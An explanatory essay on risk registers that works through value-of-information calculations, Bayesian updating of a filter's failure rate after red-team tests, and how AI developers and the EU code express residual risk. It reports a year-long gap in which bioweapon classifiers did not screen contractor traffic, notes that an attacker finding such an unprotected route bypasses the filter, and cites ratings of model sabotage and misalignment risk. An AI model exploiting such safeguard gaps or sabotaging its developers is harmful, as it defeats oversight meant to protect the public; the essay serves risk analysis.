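The published 90% interval for the severity score, 1.75 to 1.96, is also too narrow for the stated formula. In the simulation, the chance of losing control varies from 11.3% to 14.4%, which alone would move the score between about 1.59 and 2.02. With the barriers varying as well, the interval should run from about 1.5 to 2.1. The published interval must therefore come from a different calculation than the one described.

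### Whether the uncertainty changes the choice

Suppose a company faces a threat with a 10% chance of occurring and a loss of 100 if nothing stops it. The company can afford only one of two equally priced mitigations. Mitigation A has a long track record and fails with probability 0.4. Mitigation B is new, and the assessor's best guess is that it fails with probability 0.3. But she sees a 40% chance that attackers will find a way around it, which would raise its failure probability to 0.9.

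If she uses only her best guesses, the expected loss is 0.10 × 0.4 × 100 = 4.0 with A and 0.10 × 0.3 × 100 = 3.0 with B, so she recommends B. If she includes her uncertainty, B's average failure probability is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54 and its expected loss is 5.4, so she recommends A. Ignoring the uncertainty would have raised the company's expected loss by 5.4 − 4.0 = 1.4.

Henrion introduced this measure, the expected value of including uncertainty, in his doctoral thesis. Morgan and Henrion's chapter *The Value of Knowing How Little You Know* applies such tests to policy analysis. An older measure, the expected value of perfect information, is what the company would gain by learning B's true failure probability before choosing. The company has a 60% chance of learning that the probability is 0.3, in which case it would choose B and expect to lose 3.0, and a 40% chance of learning that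 it is 0.9, in which case it would choose A and expect to lose 4.0. The average expected loss is 3.4, so the information is worth 4.0 − 3.4 = 0.6.

A study of B can be worth at most 0.6 for this decision, and an imperfect one is worth less. Suppose the company tries B once under realistic conditions. If B works, its average failure probability falls to 0.35 and the company should choose B. If B fails, the average rises to 0.70 and the company should choose A.

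| What the company does | What it chooses | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Uses best guesses only | B | 5.4 |
| Includes the uncertainty | A | 4.0 |
| Tries B once first | B if it works, otherwise A | 3.8 |
| Tries B five times first | B if it fails no more than twice, otherwise A | 3.5 |
| Learns B's true value first | B if the value is 0.3, otherwise A | 3.4 |

The first trial is worth 0.22, more than a third of the value of perfect information. The next four together add about 0.26. If a trial costs 0.3, the company should choose A without testing B.

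The 1.4 also depends on which single value the assessor would have used. If she had entered B's mean of 0.54 instead of its most likely value, she would have chosen A anyway, and including the uncertainty would have added nothing. This is a good reason to put means in the register's central column.

Multiplying means can still give the wrong answer when several mitigations depend on the same unknown, as with the two identical valves. If the company installed two copies of B in series, multiplying their means would give a joint failure probability of 0.54² = 0.29, but the correct figure is 0.6 × 0.3² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.38. A single mitigation that fails with probability 0.33 would therefore look worse than the pair when it is better.

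Uncertainty also matters when someone must choose an amount and erring in one direction is worse than erring in the other. If a traveller's best guess is that she needs 100 minutes to reach her gate, she should allow more than that, because missing the flight is much worse than waiting for it. A company deciding how long to test a model before release may face a similar imbalance.

Analysts can calculate the value of information for each input separately. In *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025) recommend it over the usual sensitivity measures because it expresses how much an input matters to a decision in units such as euros. They give the example of choosing one of three Swiss sites for nuclear waste. An uncertain factor may greatly affect the chance that erosion exposes the waste within a million years without changing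 which site is best, while a factor that affects that chance less may be more likely to change the choice.

The threat's base probability does not affect the choice between A and B. A has the lower expected loss whether that probability is 1% or 50%, so a study of the threat would have no value for this decision. Yet the base probability might well have the longest bar in a tornado chart, as the threats did in the preprint's chart. The study could be valuable if the company were also considering buying neither mitigation, or spending the money on a different threat.

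These values can't be added across inputs. Two studies may each have no value alone because neither could change the choice, but be valuable together if their combined results could.

### Revising a score after tests

Now suppose the company attacks its filter 20 times and the filter fails twice. Adding the 2 failures and 18 successes turns her Beta(2, 2) into Beta(4, 20), which has a mean of 4 ÷ 24 = 0.17.

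| | Before the tests | After 2 failures in 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability (mean) | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Failure probability (90% interval) | 0.14 to 0.86 | 0.06 to 0.30 |
| Residual risk (mean) | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Residual risk (90% interval) | 0.04 to 0.26 | 0.02 to 0.09 |
| Chance that the residual risk exceeds 0.06 | 90% | 30% |

The mean residual risk is now within the board's limit, but there is still a 30% chance that the true risk is above it. A register that listed only a central value would show this entry as acceptable. The board has to decide whether 30% is low enough or to pay for more tests. If the filter kept failing one time in ten, 200 trials would bring the chance that the true risk exceeds the limit well below 1%.

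The new mean is higher than the observed failure rate of 0.10 because it also reflects the assessor's higher original estimate. Someone who started from a uniform distribution would get 3 ÷ 22 = 0.14. After 20 failures in 200 trials, the two starting distributions would give 0.108 and 0.104, so the choice would hardly matter. It matters when there are few trials, so the register should state the starting distribution as well as the test results.

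A perfect test score wouldn't justify a failure probability of zero. With no failures in 20 trials, the mean would be 2 ÷ 24 ≈ 0.08, and there would still be a 4% chance of exceeding the limit. The assessor should keep the old entry and its date so that later readers can see whether the score fell because of evidence or because someone changed their mind.

### Why failures in tests may not match failures in use

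The update treats the 20 attacks as a fair sample of what the filter will face. Paté-Cornell writes that the value of test data depends on how closely the tested part and its environment resemble the real ones. For example, engineers test model buildings on shaking tables, but the results are useful only if the model is realistic and the table reproduces the waves of a real earthquake. Similarly, the attacks used to test a filter should resemble the ones it will face. Two employees attacking it for an afternoon are a much weaker test than criminals who have months to find a weakness and can share what they learn.

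If the assessor thinks the tests only partly resemble real use, she can count each trial as half a trial. This gives Beta(3, 11), with a mean of 0.21, and raises the residual risk to 0.064, back above the limit. Discounting the trials only moves the estimate towards her original belief. If she has a specific reason to expect real attackers to succeed more often than the tests did, she should estimate the difference, perhaps by asking people who have broken such filters, and record it as a separate adjustment.

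A safeguard can also fail because it isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. The AI company uses classifiers, programs that screen a model's conversations, to block help with building biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access through these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

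Even realistic tests of the classifiers would not have revealed the gap, so an assessor also needs to check what share of traffic passes through the safeguard. If the imaginary company's filter misses 5% of traffic, its failure probability rises from 0.17 to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.17 = 0.21. That alone would lift the mean residual risk above 0.06. The calculation assumes that attackers are no more likely than other customers to use the unprotected route, but an attacker who discovered that route would get past the filter every time.

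Incidents and near misses should also lead to revisions. Paté-Cornell points out that people ignored several near misses before BP's 2010 accident in the Gulf of Mexico. But an assessor can't add three reported near misses to a beta distribution as three failures without also knowing how often the safeguard worked. If nobody records the attacks that the safeguard stops, she can learn from the reports that it can fail in a new way, but not how often it does.

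### What the EU asks for

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for models that pose what European Union law calls systemic risk. In a statement, the experts who led its drafting describe the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act and say this chapter concerns the most advanced models on the European market.

CSET explains that developers must estimate the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify. They must base these estimates on model evaluations, such as red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people do harm, and on risk models of how a scenario might unfold after release. They also use information from monitoring after release in the analysis.

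The code calls for both quantities that a register needs, but it allows a single word such as "moderate", so readers may never see an interval or the chance of exceeding a limit. The code partly compensates by requiring criteria for accepting a risk, with a safety margin that allows for errors in the assessment and for mitigations that people might circumvent or disable.

The acceptance criteria rely mainly on tiers of model capability, which don't measure harm. Touzet and colleagues argue that capability scores are only inputs to a risk model, because they don't show who would use the capability, against what target, or with what result. They outline an alternative in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the risk models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

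### How one developer words its residual risk

Anthropic publishes regular risk reports, which state their overall conclusions in words. Its report on sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, for example, calls the risk "very low but not negligible". According to The Next Web, the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August 2026.

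A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists two other risks rated "low". The company was less sure than before about AI that automates research and development, because its best task-based tests had become too easy to measure further progress. It also acknowledged substantial uncertainty about new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The commentary notes that offensive hacking had no formal rating, although it accounted for more of the report's changes than any other subject.

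The explanations around these ratings are useful because they show how firm each judgement is, but the ratings themselves are harder to use. A move from "very low" to "low" shows that the risk rose, but not whether it doubled or increased a hundredfold. A reader who tolerates a risk of one in 10,000 also cannot tell whether "low" meets that standard.

A company with no failure data could still publish a wide range and label it as its own judgement. A single percentage would be falsely precise, as percentages in the bow-tie preprint often are. A range such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 a year" would convey nearly as much uncertainty as "low" but give critics a specific claim to challenge.

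Outside reviewers can challenge the reasoning even without a number. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined the argument in Anthropic's February report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had access to some unpublished material. It found significant problems with the argument's rigour and concluded that the report did not adequately support the rating. This doesn't mean METR considered the risk high. In a register, its objection would change the provenance and probably widen the interval, even if the central value stayed the same.

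In April 2026, Anthropic changed its policy to let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Such reviews still depend on what a company reveals. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad as those in the August report, but would not have expected Anthropic to choose to disclose them all. If customers or regulators compare companies only by their ratings, a company that finds and reports a gap in its safeguards may look more dangerous than one that never checked.
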